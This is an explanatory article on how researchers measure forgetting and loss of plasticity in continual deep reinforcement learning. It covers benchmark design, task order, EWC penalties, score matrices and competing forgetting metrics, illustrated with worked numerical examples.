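# Measuring Stability and Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning

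## What stability and plasticity mean for a learning agent

In continual reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward in a changing environment or through a series of tasks, using the same neural network throughout. The agent needs stability, meaning that it keeps its performance on earlier tasks while it learns later ones, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data or new tasks after earlier learning. Improving one often worsens the other, which researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma, so anyone who reports a gain in one has to show what happened to the other.

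Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, add a further requirement, scalability, which means the agent has to learn with limited memory and computation. The tension between stability and plasticity depends on these limits, because an agent without them could store all its data and train a separate model for every task, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Some recent theory doesn't divide learning into tasks and treats plasticity as information flowing from an agent's observations to its actions. Lucas and Precup (2026) try to maximise this quantity in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*.

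### The parts of a learning agent

An agent is a program that, at each time step, receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to control a simulated ant-like robot by setting the torques at its eight joints. The reward depended on how far the ant moved forwards and how large its actions were, and each attempt, or episode, lasted up to 1,000 steps.

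The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over the possible actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy, or an estimate of the return to expect from each state (the state's value), or both. The network is a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers of simple units. Training starts from a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on a small batch of data. The algorithm works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then takes a gradient step:

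new weight = old weight − α × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight),

where α is a small step size. Only the current batch enters this rule. If a weight also mattered for something the agent learned a million steps ago, nothing in the step takes account of it.

Many algorithms therefore keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample at random for training. Random sampling breaks up the similarity between consecutive moments in a game. A buffer that still holds experience from old tasks also protects against forgetting, because the network keeps training on it. Buffer size can therefore determine the result of an experiment, even though it looks like a technical detail.

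A task sequence is the ordered list of tasks the agent trains on, each for a fixed number of steps. In one of the ant experiments, the tasks differed only in the friction between feet and floor, which changed every 2 million steps. In other sequences, each task is a new robotic manipulation job or a new game. The simplest training method is fine-tuning, which keeps taking gradient steps on one network from task to task, with no protection against forgetting.

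### Where the dilemma comes from

The problem of balancing stability and plasticity is older than deep learning. In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) studied networks that sort input patterns into categories without a teacher. They wanted these networks to be plastic towards significant new events and stable towards irrelevant or often repeated ones. The part of their network that handles familiar patterns could not do both alone. It was either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it kept recoding existing ones. They added a second subsystem that detects unfamiliar patterns and resets the first, so that the network can search for a better category or create a new one. In this early form, the dilemma was largely about when to learn.

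*The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, a more recent paper on the same family of models, points out that catastrophic forgetting entered the literature a little later. The standard demonstration is a 1989 arithmetic experiment, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them all, then on the 17 "twos" sums. Within one to five passes over the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and after fifteen passes it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise.

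A separate line of work in psychology met the opposite problem. In simulations of how people acquire words, networks made fewer errors on items they had met early than on items introduced late, even when the researchers controlled for how often each item appeared. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, call this entrenchment and criticize the field for treating too much plasticity and too much stability as different subjects. The two are still partly separate. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, notes that researchers have mostly studied stability across sequences of tasks and plasticity within single tasks. Much of the difficulty in measuring both at once arises because researchers developed the two sets of scores in different experiments.

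### Two failures that need two scores

Catastrophic forgetting is a large fall in performance on earlier tasks caused by later learning. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in the ability to learn over the course of training, whether or not old skills survive. Dohare and colleagues showed it by training networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, and it didn't need to remember earlier tasks. The pairs were of similar difficulty throughout, so a falling score meant that the networks were learning less well. Their networks reached up to 88% correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, or below it.

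Suppose four hypothetical agents are each trained on the same sequence of fifty tasks, and we look only at the first and last tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1. In a reference run, a freshly initialised agent trained on either task alone reaches 0.9.

| Agent | Task 1, just after training on it | Task 1, at the end | Task 50, at the end | Mean of the two final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
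| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose agent A has forgotten task 1 but still learns as well as a new network, while agent B has forgotten nothing but can barely learn. Agent C has both problems, and agent D has neither. A and B have the same mean final score, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to someone choosing one for a real job. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) criticized average accuracy in image classification for the same reason, and proposed separate measures of forgetting and of failure to learn. A retention score alone is also inadequate because it rates B and D equally.

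Real learners also fall into these different cells. Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested the same standard optimiser, Adam, on two streams of image tasks. In the first stream, everything useful from earlier tasks carried over to the next, so a learner that remembered should have kept improving. Adam hardly improved, which they interpreted as forgetting and relearning. In the second stream, each task scrambled the pixels anew, and Adam got worse with every task, ending up well below a copy that restarted from scratch each time. Many of the existing methods they tested suffered from forgetting, loss of plasticity, or both.

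### Two things that go by the name of plasticity

Agent B's low score on task 50 could have come about in two quite different ways, and the literature uses "plasticity" for both.

One reason a network may learn a new task poorly is that its training deliberately limits how far its weights move. A common protection against forgetting adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, the old task's loss is *w*², and the new task's loss is (*w* − 1)². The old loss is lowest at *w* = 0 and the new one at *w* = 1. Training on the new task with a penalty of strength λ means minimising (*w* − 1)² + λ*w*², which gives *w* = 1/(1 + λ).

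| Penalty λ | Weight after training | Loss on old task | Loss on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

No choice of λ improves one task without making the other worse. Chaudhry and colleagues call the resulting inability to learn *intransigence*, and they expect stronger protection to reduce forgetting but increase intransigence, and weaker protection to do the reverse. This trade-off arises because the tasks share one weight, and a network with a spare second weight could fit both. Similarly, Chaudhry and colleagues argue that if intransigence always rises when forgetting falls, and vice versa, either the network has no spare capacity or the method uses its capacity badly.

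Plasticity in the other sense is whether gradient steps still work. The old simulations of word learning are a clear example. Each unit's output *s* lies between 0 and 1, and the size of a weight change is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). This factor falls from 0.25 at *s* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *s* = 0.99, so a unit that early training has pushed to an extreme changes about 25 times more slowly, even when its answer is completely wrong. Fahlman's old trick of adding a constant of 0.1 to the factor cuts the ratio to about 3. In the simulations by Mermillod and colleagues, the advantage of early items disappeared once they added this constant.

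Modern networks fail in other ways. In the ant experiments, the weights grew steadily and most units became dormant, meaning their activation stayed close to zero. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) finds several separate mechanisms of plasticity loss, and that treating several of them together makes the loss negligible on a range of synthetic tests.

No old skill depends on a dormant unit, so reviving one can restore plasticity, in the sense of trainability, without causing forgetting. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks trainable with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of little-used units at every step, and they concluded that loss of plasticity is not inherent in neural networks. Elsayed and Mahmood addressed both forgetting and loss of plasticity with one update rule. It adds random noise to each weight's gradient and multiplies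 the whole step by (1 − *U*), where *U* is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how useful the weight is. This keeps useful weights nearly fixed while the noise perturbs the useless ones.

Many remedies for lost plasticity do have drawbacks. Resetting the whole network restores learning but causes sharp drops in performance, according to *AltNet* (2025), which proposes a way to avoid them. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that continual backpropagation has no mechanism for keeping skills that current experience no longer exercises. Conversely, Mermillod and colleagues found that catastrophic forgetting was much weaker once a network's weights had become entrenched. Because a network that can hardly change also forgets little, an excellent retention score is sometimes a symptom of lost plasticity.

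### Why reinforcement learning is harder to measure than classification

In image classification, the experimenter gives every method the same pictures and scores it by the fraction of test pictures it labels correctly. Most of this does not apply to reinforcement learning.

The agent's own policy produces its data. A simulated ant that falls over immediately trains only on the states leading up to the fall. Dohare and colleagues point out that an algorithm's ability to learn is therefore confounded with its ability to generate informative data. For example, an agent that never finds the reward in task 3 will score zero even if its network can still learn, so the score alone can't distinguish failed exploration from lost plasticity. Results also vary more from run to run than in supervised learning. Dohare and colleagues averaged 30 runs for their image tasks and 100 for the ant with changing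 friction.

Learning targets move even within a single task. Most value-learning methods train the network's estimate for the current state towards

target = reward + γ × (the network's own estimate for the next state),

with γ the discount factor. Say the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the next state's estimate is 10. The target is then 10.9. Later in training the estimate for that same next state has risen to 50, and the target for the same event is 50.5. The game has not changed at all, yet the network has to fit a new answer. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that significant loss of plasticity can occur in environments that never change. The ant provides a stark example. With friction held constant, performance under a standard algorithm, PPO, rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the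 ant was failing every episode. An evaluation that looks for trouble only at task boundaries would file this under bad luck on task 1.

Reward scales also differ between tasks. If an agent earns 5,000 on one task and 20 on another, its mean return is 2,510. If it then forgets the second task completely, the mean falls by only 0.4%, to 2,500. Researchers therefore normally rescale each task's return to a common range, and their choice of method affects every number computed from the rescaled returns. Reward scale also affects learning. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* attributes a significant fraction of the plasticity loss previously seen in deep reinforcement learning to the size of the numbers the network has to predict.

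Finally, an agent's score on a task can fall even though it has kept the skill. Two tasks may show the agent the same screen but reward opposite actions. Kessler and others, cited by Meinert and colleagues, gave each such task its own output head (a separate last layer) and let the agent use reward feedback to find the right one. An agent that picks the wrong head will do badly on a task it still knows how to do. This failure is not forgetting, and it needs a different remedy.

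### The score matrix

Most measures in use start from a table of scores. After the agent finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on every task in the sequence. The entry p(i,j) is the score on task j after training through task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks and scores between 0 and 1.

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
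| After training on task 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Each column shows the history of one task. Task 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40, and task 2 falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The formulas for forgetting all compare entries within a column. The diagonal entries, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, are the end-of-task performance p(j,j), which is the score on each task when its own training ends. Entries above the diagonal are scores on tasks the agent has not trained on yet. Papers usually report the mean of the bottom row, here 0.57, as average performance.

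The falling diagonal could mean that the agent is losing plasticity or that task 3 is harder. Training a fresh agent on each task helps tell these apart. If a fresh agent reaches 0.62 on task 3, the experienced agent, at 0.60, learns about as well as a new one. If the fresh agent reaches 0.90, the 0.30 shortfall needs another explanation. Dohare and colleagues faced the same problem in an image experiment that went from 5 classes to 100, where accuracy would drop anyway with more classes to choose from. They compared the network at each stage with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after about 40 classes, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the retrained one.

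The shortfall still does not show which kind of plasticity is missing. Fine-tuning does not protect old weights, so a fine-tuned agent's shortfall probably comes from the state of the network or from exploration. For an agent with a strong penalty on weight changes, the penalty, the state of the network and exploration are all possible causes.

The matrix also does not show how performance changes between end-of-task tests. Performance on task 1 might have dropped to 0.05 shortly after task 2 began and then recovered to 0.60, a temporary collapse known as the stability gap, and the matrix would look the same. It does not show learning speed either. If one agent reached 0.80 on task 2 after a tenth of the allotted steps and another only at the very end, both would have the same entry.

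## Designing the experiment

Before filling in a score matrix, researchers have to decide which tasks the agent will meet, in what order, for how long and with what help. These decisions can affect the score as much as the choice of method.

### Which tasks to use

A task is only useful in a sequence if a fresh agent can learn it within the training budget, because otherwise there is nothing to forget. The task should also take a fresh agent some time to learn, or earlier experience cannot speed up the learning.

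To build *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) started with 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, dropped those that were too easy or too hard for a budget of one million steps, and chose ten, such as hammering and closing a window. In every task, the agent receives the same kind of input, 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and outputs four numbers as its action, so one network can be used for all of them. CW10 is the ten tasks in a fixed order, and CW20 is CW10 run twice. The benchmark can measure forgetting and, because the tasks are related, whether earlier learning helps later learning.

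*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) combines four families of tasks chosen for different purposes. The six Atari games mainly test forgetting, because they have so little in common that almost nothing transfers between them. Procgen games have program-generated levels. The agent trains on 200 levels of each game and is tested on the full range, so its test scores depend on both memory and the ability to generalise. MiniHack has 15 navigation tasks that share the same graphics, with an easy version for training and usually a harder one for testing, and here earlier tasks did help later ones. CHORES puts a household robot in realistic rooms. Three of its four sequences each change only one thing (the room, the chore or the object), which in principle shows which kind of change causes forgetting. In practice, the agents learned a little of the first task in each sequence and, with one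 exception, almost nothing afterwards, so the forgetting scores mean little.

A benchmark that works well at its normal difficulty can give misleading forgetting scores when it is made harder, because an agent that learns little has little to forget. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) has eight scenarios in the shooter game *Doom*. In its cross-domain sequences, the goal is always to shoot enemies, but the scenery and the look of the enemies change. In its cross-objective sequences, the goal changes too, so the agent has to hunt enemies in one task and hide from them in another. On a harder version of the cross-objective sequence, EWC, a common method for reducing forgetting, got a perfect forgetting score of 0.00, but its average performance was only 0.07.

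All of these benchmarks have a fixed list of tasks, whereas *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) generates them. Agents, usually two, cook and deliver soup together in a grid-based kitchen, as in the video game *Overcooked*, and each task is a new kitchen. A program places the pots, counters and walls at random, then checks that the agents can complete a soup. The size of the grid and the density of obstacles set the difficulty. The simulation runs on a graphics processor, so a run of 100 tasks, with 100 million steps per task, takes about four hours. The drawback is that the tasks lack variety, since they all involve making soup.

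Generators also carry a risk, which Meinert and colleagues point out about their own proposed benchmark. Someone could train and tune an agent on many instances from the public generator until it copes with every variation, and then submit it. The agent would score well without learning anything during the test.

A more artificial design can make forgetting easier to isolate. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from one control problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and multiplies the state vector by a different random orthogonal matrix for each task. This rotates or mirrors the state without losing information, and the physics, rewards and actions stay the same. The tasks should therefore be about equally hard for a fresh network, so a falling diagonal in the score matrix can't be explained by harder tasks. One network learned three such tasks when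 trained on them all at once, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the catastrophic forgetting that occurred under sequential fine-tuning. The design is a poor test of whether an agent can reuse skills across tasks that really differ.

The *CRoSS* (2026) benchmark extends the Continual World idea to two-wheeled robots with richer sensors. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adds safety limits to Continual World and to two simulated robots that suffer damage, so an agent can fail by breaking a limit even if its reward does not drop. *Forager* (2026) is a lightweight testbed in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning, and criticizes current benchmarks for mostly adding changes to existing environments. It calls for simulated worlds so big that extra network capacity always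 helps, because any finite agent would then have to keep learning forever.

### In what order

To choose a task order, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network on the first task of each pair, continued training it on the second, and compared its learning curve on the second task with that of an agent trained from scratch. They then arranged the ten tasks so that the amount of help from earlier tasks varied widely along the sequence.

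Task order had a large effect on the results. EWC averaged 0.66 on CW10 in the standard order but 0.46 and 0.48 in two random orders. The 90% intervals extended at most 0.05 either side of these averages, so running only the standard order would have given a precise estimate that was about 0.2 too high for either random order. Over 20 random orders, EWC averaged 0.53. PackNet, the best method, also did worse than in the standard order, but it still beat EWC every time.

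Ordering tasks from easy to hard can also change the results. In MEAL, agents that first trained on five easy and five medium kitchens averaged 0.65 on five hard ones. Agents that trained on the same amount of data from only hard kitchens averaged 0.33 on the corresponding tasks, although both figures varied a lot between runs.

The safest design therefore averages over several task orders. *ACCRUE* (2026), which proposes a training method for robot foundation models, used four task orders and four random seeds. COOM can shuffle its tasks, but its makers kept a fixed order because they could not do enough runs to average over different orders. That is reasonable as long as the conclusions apply only to that order.

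### How many tasks

Tomilin and colleagues note in MEAL that most papers on continual reinforcement learning use only 3 to 10 tasks. Their comparison of two versions of EWC shows that results from a short sequence can be very misleading.

EWC, short for Elastic Weight Consolidation, is one version of the penalty on moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks. After each task, the algorithm estimates how sensitive the agent's action probabilities are to each weight: it takes the slope of the log-probability of an action with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over a sample of situations. The result is the weight's importance, *F* (formally, an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). While the agent trains on a new task, it minimises

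loss on the new task + λ × (sum over earlier tasks *t* and weights *i*) *F*(t,i) × (θ(i) − θ\*(t,i))²,

where θ(i) is the current value of weight *i*, θ\*(t,i) is its value when task *t* ended, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with an importance near zero can move freely, while an important one behaves as if a spring were pulling it back to its old value.

The trouble is the sum over earlier tasks. Every finished task adds another set of springs, and none ever comes off. Online EWC keeps a single running importance for each weight and lets it fade:

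new importance = γ × old importance + importance for the latest task.

MEAL sets γ to 0.9. If each task adds an importance of 1 to some weight, EWC's total after 99 tasks is 99, while Online EWC's total levels off at 10.

In the earlier example of a network with a single weight *w*, the optimum is *w* = 0 for the old tasks and *w* = 1 for the new one. If every earlier task adds 1 to the total importance *S* and λ is 0.1, training ends at *w* = 1/(1 + 0.1*S*).

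| Earlier tasks | *S* with EWC | New-task loss with EWC | *S* with Online EWC | New-task loss with Online EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.22 | 6.1 | 0.14 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.82 | 10.0 | 0.25 |

MEAL's results on easy kitchens follow this pattern. A score of 1 there means as many soups as one perfect cook could deliver alone.

| Sequence | EWC | Online EWC |
|---|---|---|
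| 10 tasks | 1.60 ± 0.08 | 1.55 ± 0.02 |
| 100 tasks | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 1.45 ± 0.05 |

With 10 tasks, the two methods were indistinguishable, with EWC slightly ahead if anything. With 100 tasks, an agent could match EWC's score by delivering 1.6 in 14 of the kitchens and nothing in the other 86. In MEAL's main experiments, with 20 tasks, EWC was already behind by 1.00 to 1.61. Both methods had forgotten almost nothing, so the gap came from differences in how well they learned the new kitchens.

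This result applies only to EWC with one fixed λ. A weaker penalty might have done better over 100 tasks, but finding it would have required tuning on a sequence of that length. Longer sequences also don't always change how methods rank. When Wołczyk and colleagues extended their tests to 30 tasks, PackNet still did much better than EWC.

Papers use the name "EWC" for different algorithms. The version in Continual World adds up each weight's importance across tasks without decay, but pulls the weights only towards their values after the most recent task. Papers also differ on which networks to penalise. Continual World and COOM found that penalising changes to the value network as well as the policy made results worse, whereas in MEAL it helped EWC. Anyone reporting a result for EWC should write out the penalty and list the networks it covers.

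### How long each task lasts, and whether it comes back

Training budgets range from 200,000 steps per task in COOM to 100 million in MEAL. Steps in different simulators aren't comparable, so the learning curve of an agent trained from scratch is a better guide to whether a budget is long enough. If the curve is still climbing steeply when training ends, the end-of-task score depends as much on how fast the agent learns as on what it can eventually do.

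Repeating tasks controls for their difficulty, because if an agent learns the same task less well the second time, the task can't have become harder. CW20 goes through its ten tasks twice. The established Atari sequence goes through its six games five times, although Powers and colleagues had the resources for only two rounds. MEAL and COOM each include tests that repeat a sequence ten times. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) instead repeats tasks to measure how quickly an agent recovers a skill after other tasks have interfered with it.

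The procedure for switching tasks also affects the scores. In Continual World, the agent starts each task with an empty replay buffer and acts at random for its first 10,000 steps. Wołczyk and colleagues measured the effect of this by training agents on the same task twice in a row. They scored forward transfer, the gain in learning speed over a fresh agent, on a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 is the maximum. An agent that has just learned the task ought to score close to 1, but the average was 0.38. Keeping the old buffer raised it to 0.58, and leaving out the random steps raised it to 0.61. The switching procedure therefore causes some of what looks like poor plasticity in such an experiment. A write-up should state what happens to the buffer, the exploration and the optimiser's internal averages at each switch. Continual World resets those averages, while MEAL carries them over.

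### What the agent is told

Many benchmarks tell the agent which task it is facing, in both training and testing. The network can receive the task's identity as an extra input, usually a one-hot code (a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of the current task), or it can have a separate output head for each task and use the task's identity to pick the right one.

The heads make a large difference. Removing them in MEAL cut the scores of all three methods tested to roughly a third, while removing the one-hot code had no measurable effect. In COOM, using a single head lowered EWC's score from 0.65 to 0.32 and PackNet's from 0.84 to 0.68. Wołczyk and colleagues found a milder effect when they replaced the heads with a one-hot code, with EWC's forgetting rising from 0.03 to 0.14 and PackNet's staying near zero.

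Tomilin and colleagues think that, without separate heads, the tasks in MEAL interfere with each other in the shared last layer. This is plausible, because MEAL's standard penalty protects only the layers before the heads. But in another MEAL experiment, where the kitchen stayed the same and the agent's cooking partner changed, separate heads helped Online EWC and not fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rewrites the shared layers, so an old head soon receives inputs it no longer fits.

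Heads also affect how the experiment measures plasticity, because each new task starts with a fresh last layer, which may hide a decline in the rest of the network. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the heads may explain why MEAL showed less loss of plasticity than earlier studies. In CW20, even a repeated task gets a new head, so the agent can't simply reuse the one it trained before.

Withholding the task's identity is fair only if the agent can infer the task from its observations. Atari games look different, and CHORES supplies a picture of the goal, but an agent in Continual World cannot tell from the 12 numbers it observes which task the arm should do. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* presents the version without an identifier as a harder variant.

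The number of tasks is also information that a method may depend on. PackNet reserves a share of the network's weights for each task and then freezes them. In CW20 the share was 5%, so 20 tasks use up the whole network. PackNet therefore requires the number of tasks in advance, which makes its strong results less relevant to an agent that must keep learning new tasks indefinitely.

### Testing and reference runs

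The number of tests grows with the square of the number of tasks. Continual World tests the agent on all tasks every 20,000 steps, with 10 attempts of 200 steps each, which makes 1,000 rounds of testing over CW20. If each round covers all 20 places in the sequence, it takes 40,000 steps, so testing takes 40 million steps in total, compared with 20 million for training. Test steps need less computation because the network doesn't update, but they still take time.

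Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, a single test will typically be off by about 0.16. Averaging five consecutive tests, as Wołczyk and colleagues do for some of their scores, reduces this to about 0.07. However, averaging also makes short drops in performance harder to see, and only frequent testing can catch them.

Papers should report how often they test the agent as a number of tests per task. In MEAL, for example, the main text specifies a test every 100 network updates, but the table of settings specifies one every 5. A task lasts only 122 updates, so the first interval would give about one test per task and the second about 24.

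Reference runs also take a lot of computation. Continual World, COOM and MEAL all include them. Powers and colleagues omit them because they would roughly double the computation, and instead compare the agent's score on a task before training on it with that of an untrained agent. This takes much less computation, but it is a poor substitute for measuring plasticity because it can't show whether the agent learns the task faster or slower than a fresh one. Sequences that repeat tasks need fewer reference runs, and CW20 needs only ten different ones. The reference agent should have the same number of steps per task as the continual agent, as in *ACCRUE*.

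A second kind of reference trains one network on all tasks at once. In Continual World, this network scored 0.51, or 0.65 with rescaled rewards, and PackNet beat both scores while learning the tasks one by one, so this reference is not necessarily an upper limit.

### Random seeds and a common scale

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the network's starting weights. Researchers repeat each experiment with several seeds to see how much the result varies. The main benchmarks differ in how many seeds they use and how they put scores from different tasks on one scale.

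| Benchmark | Seeds | Reported spread | How the scale works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | 20 | 90% interval | Fraction of successful attempts |
| COOM | 10 | 95% interval | 0 is a random agent, 1 is a standard algorithm trained until it stops improving |
| MEAL | 5 | 95% interval | 1 is the best a single cook could do |
| CORA | 5 (3 for CHORES) | Standard error | Changes in score are divided by the run's own best return on that task |

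If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 0.07 either side with 20 seeds, 0.19 with 5 and 0.37 with 3. With three seeds, a difference of 0.2 between two methods is therefore only weak evidence that one is better. CORA's graphs show bands of one standard error, which with three seeds are less than a quarter as wide as the 95% intervals MEAL uses and make its results look more certain. Continual World computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 20 results at random from the 20 available, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much their mean varies.

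MEAL is a good example of normalisation. For each kitchen, Tomilin and colleagues calculate how many soups one cook could make in an episode, and that number counts as a score of 1. In a small kitchen, a soup might take 15 steps of walking, 18 of handling ingredients and 20 of cooking. That makes 53 steps, so 7 soups fit in an episode of 400 steps. In a larger kitchen with 33 steps of walking, only 5 fit.

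Two agents working together can score above 1. The usual formula for forward transfer divides by 1 minus the reference run's average score, so the divisor is negative when that average exceeds 1. If the reference averaged 1.2 and the continual agent 1.4, the formula would give 0.2/(−0.2) = −1, even though the continual agent learned faster. Rescaling the scores so that they can't exceed 1 before using the formula avoids this problem.

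CORA's method has a different weakness, because it measures forgetting relative to each run's own performance. An agent that peaked at 1,000 points and fell to 500 gets the same forgetting score as one that peaked at 20 and fell to 10.

### Memory and computation

Storing more past experience often makes an agent more stable. On COOM's four-task cross-domain sequence, an agent that kept all its past experience had a forgetting score of −0.01, compared with 0.63 for fine-tuning. But it used over 500 GB of memory, compared with about 35 GB for most methods, and took about 25 hours instead of 16 or 17. Tomilin and colleagues had to leave it out of the eight-task sequences. A table that listed only forgetting scores would make it look like one of the best methods.

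Wołczyk and colleagues report these costs for Continual World, with fine-tuning as the baseline.

| Method | Computing time | Stored network parameters | Stored past examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.0 | none |
| EWC | 1.13 | 2.0 | none |
| PackNet | 1.15 | 1.5 | none |
| A-GEM (checks each update against old examples) | 1.47 | 1.0 | 1 million |
| Keeping all experience | 2.20 | 1.0 | 20 million |

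EWC's extra parameters are the old weights and their importances. Storing a separate set for every task would make their number grow with the length of the task sequence, so Wołczyk and colleagues keep only a running sum.

Adding an output head for each task also makes the network grow. In MEAL's easy kitchens, the shared layers of the policy network have about 180,000 weights and each head adds 774, so 100 tasks add about 77,000 weights, or 43%. A comparison between a method with heads and one without should either give the network without heads as many weights as the other or report both sizes next to the scores.

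## How to measure what the agent keeps

Every measure of forgetting subtracts a later score on a task from an earlier one. Papers differ in which two scores they use, whether they divide the difference by anything, and how they treat negative values. For some runs, whether the agent seems to have forgotten or improved depends on these choices.

### The basic formula and its variants

In Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues compare the score on each task at the end of its own training with the score after the whole sequence. With N tasks,

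forgetting on task j = p(j,j) − p(N,j),

and they average this over all N tasks. In the three-task score matrix from the first section, task 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and task 2 from 0.80 to 0.70, while task 3 had only just finished. Forgetting is therefore (0.50 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.20.

The last task always adds zero to the sum. Pan and colleagues leave it out and divide by N − 1, which gives 0.30 for the same matrix. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N makes the result about 5% larger with 20 tasks and 50% larger with three.

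Backward transfer reverses the subtraction, taking the final score minus the end-of-task score and averaging over the N − 1 earlier tasks. Here it is −0.30. A positive value means later training raised the average score on the earlier tasks, which Wołczyk and colleagues did not see in practice.

When scores only fall, as in that matrix, most of the variants give the same result. In the following invented run, scores both rise and fall.

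| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 | Score on task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| After training on task 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The agent's performance collapses and then mostly recovers on task 1, improves and then falls back to where it started on task 2, and improves on task 3. Here is the forgetting on each task according to six measures.

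| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-task score minus final score | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| The same, with negative values set to zero | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Best earlier score minus final score | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| The same, divided by the best score in the run (CORA, first version) | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| End-of-task score minus the mean of all later scores | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
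| Time-weighted relative drop (MEAL, with λ = 1) | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The basic formula shows a slight average improvement on the agent's old tasks, but only because the gain on task 3 outweighs the loss on task 1. Setting negative values to zero before averaging keeps the loss visible but discards the gain. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malicious software, reports positive backward transfer and forgetting as separate numbers, which keeps both visible.

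Setting negative values to zero also makes noise look like forgetting. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on an old task both before and after later training, and each test consists of ten attempts. The difference between the two test results will have a standard deviation of about 0.22. With negative differences set to zero, the agent will seem to have forgotten about 0.09 on average, although its true success rate hasn't changed. Averaging over more tasks or seeds doesn't remove this error, but making more attempts per test reduces it.

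Using the best earlier score changes the result for tasks like task 2, where the agent improved after the task's own training and then lost that improvement. Powers and colleagues used this version in the first release of CORA, in October 2021. They divided each drop by the best score the run ever reached on that task and multiplied by ten, so the 0.08 in the table would appear as 0.8.

In the published version, Powers and colleagues changed the formula to compare the score just before training on a later task with the score just after it:

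forgetting of task i caused by task j = (p(j−1,i) − p(j,i)) / best score on task i.

For task 1 in the example, training on task 2 caused forgetting of 0.75, training on task 3 reversed 0.625 of it, and training on task 4 changed nothing. These values show which task caused the forgetting. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026), which measures forgetting against the mean of all later scores, a small proportion of task pairs caused most of the forgetting. But the three values for task 1 add up to 0.125, which is the end-of-task score minus the final score, divided by the best score, so an average of such values can't show that task 1 ever collapsed.

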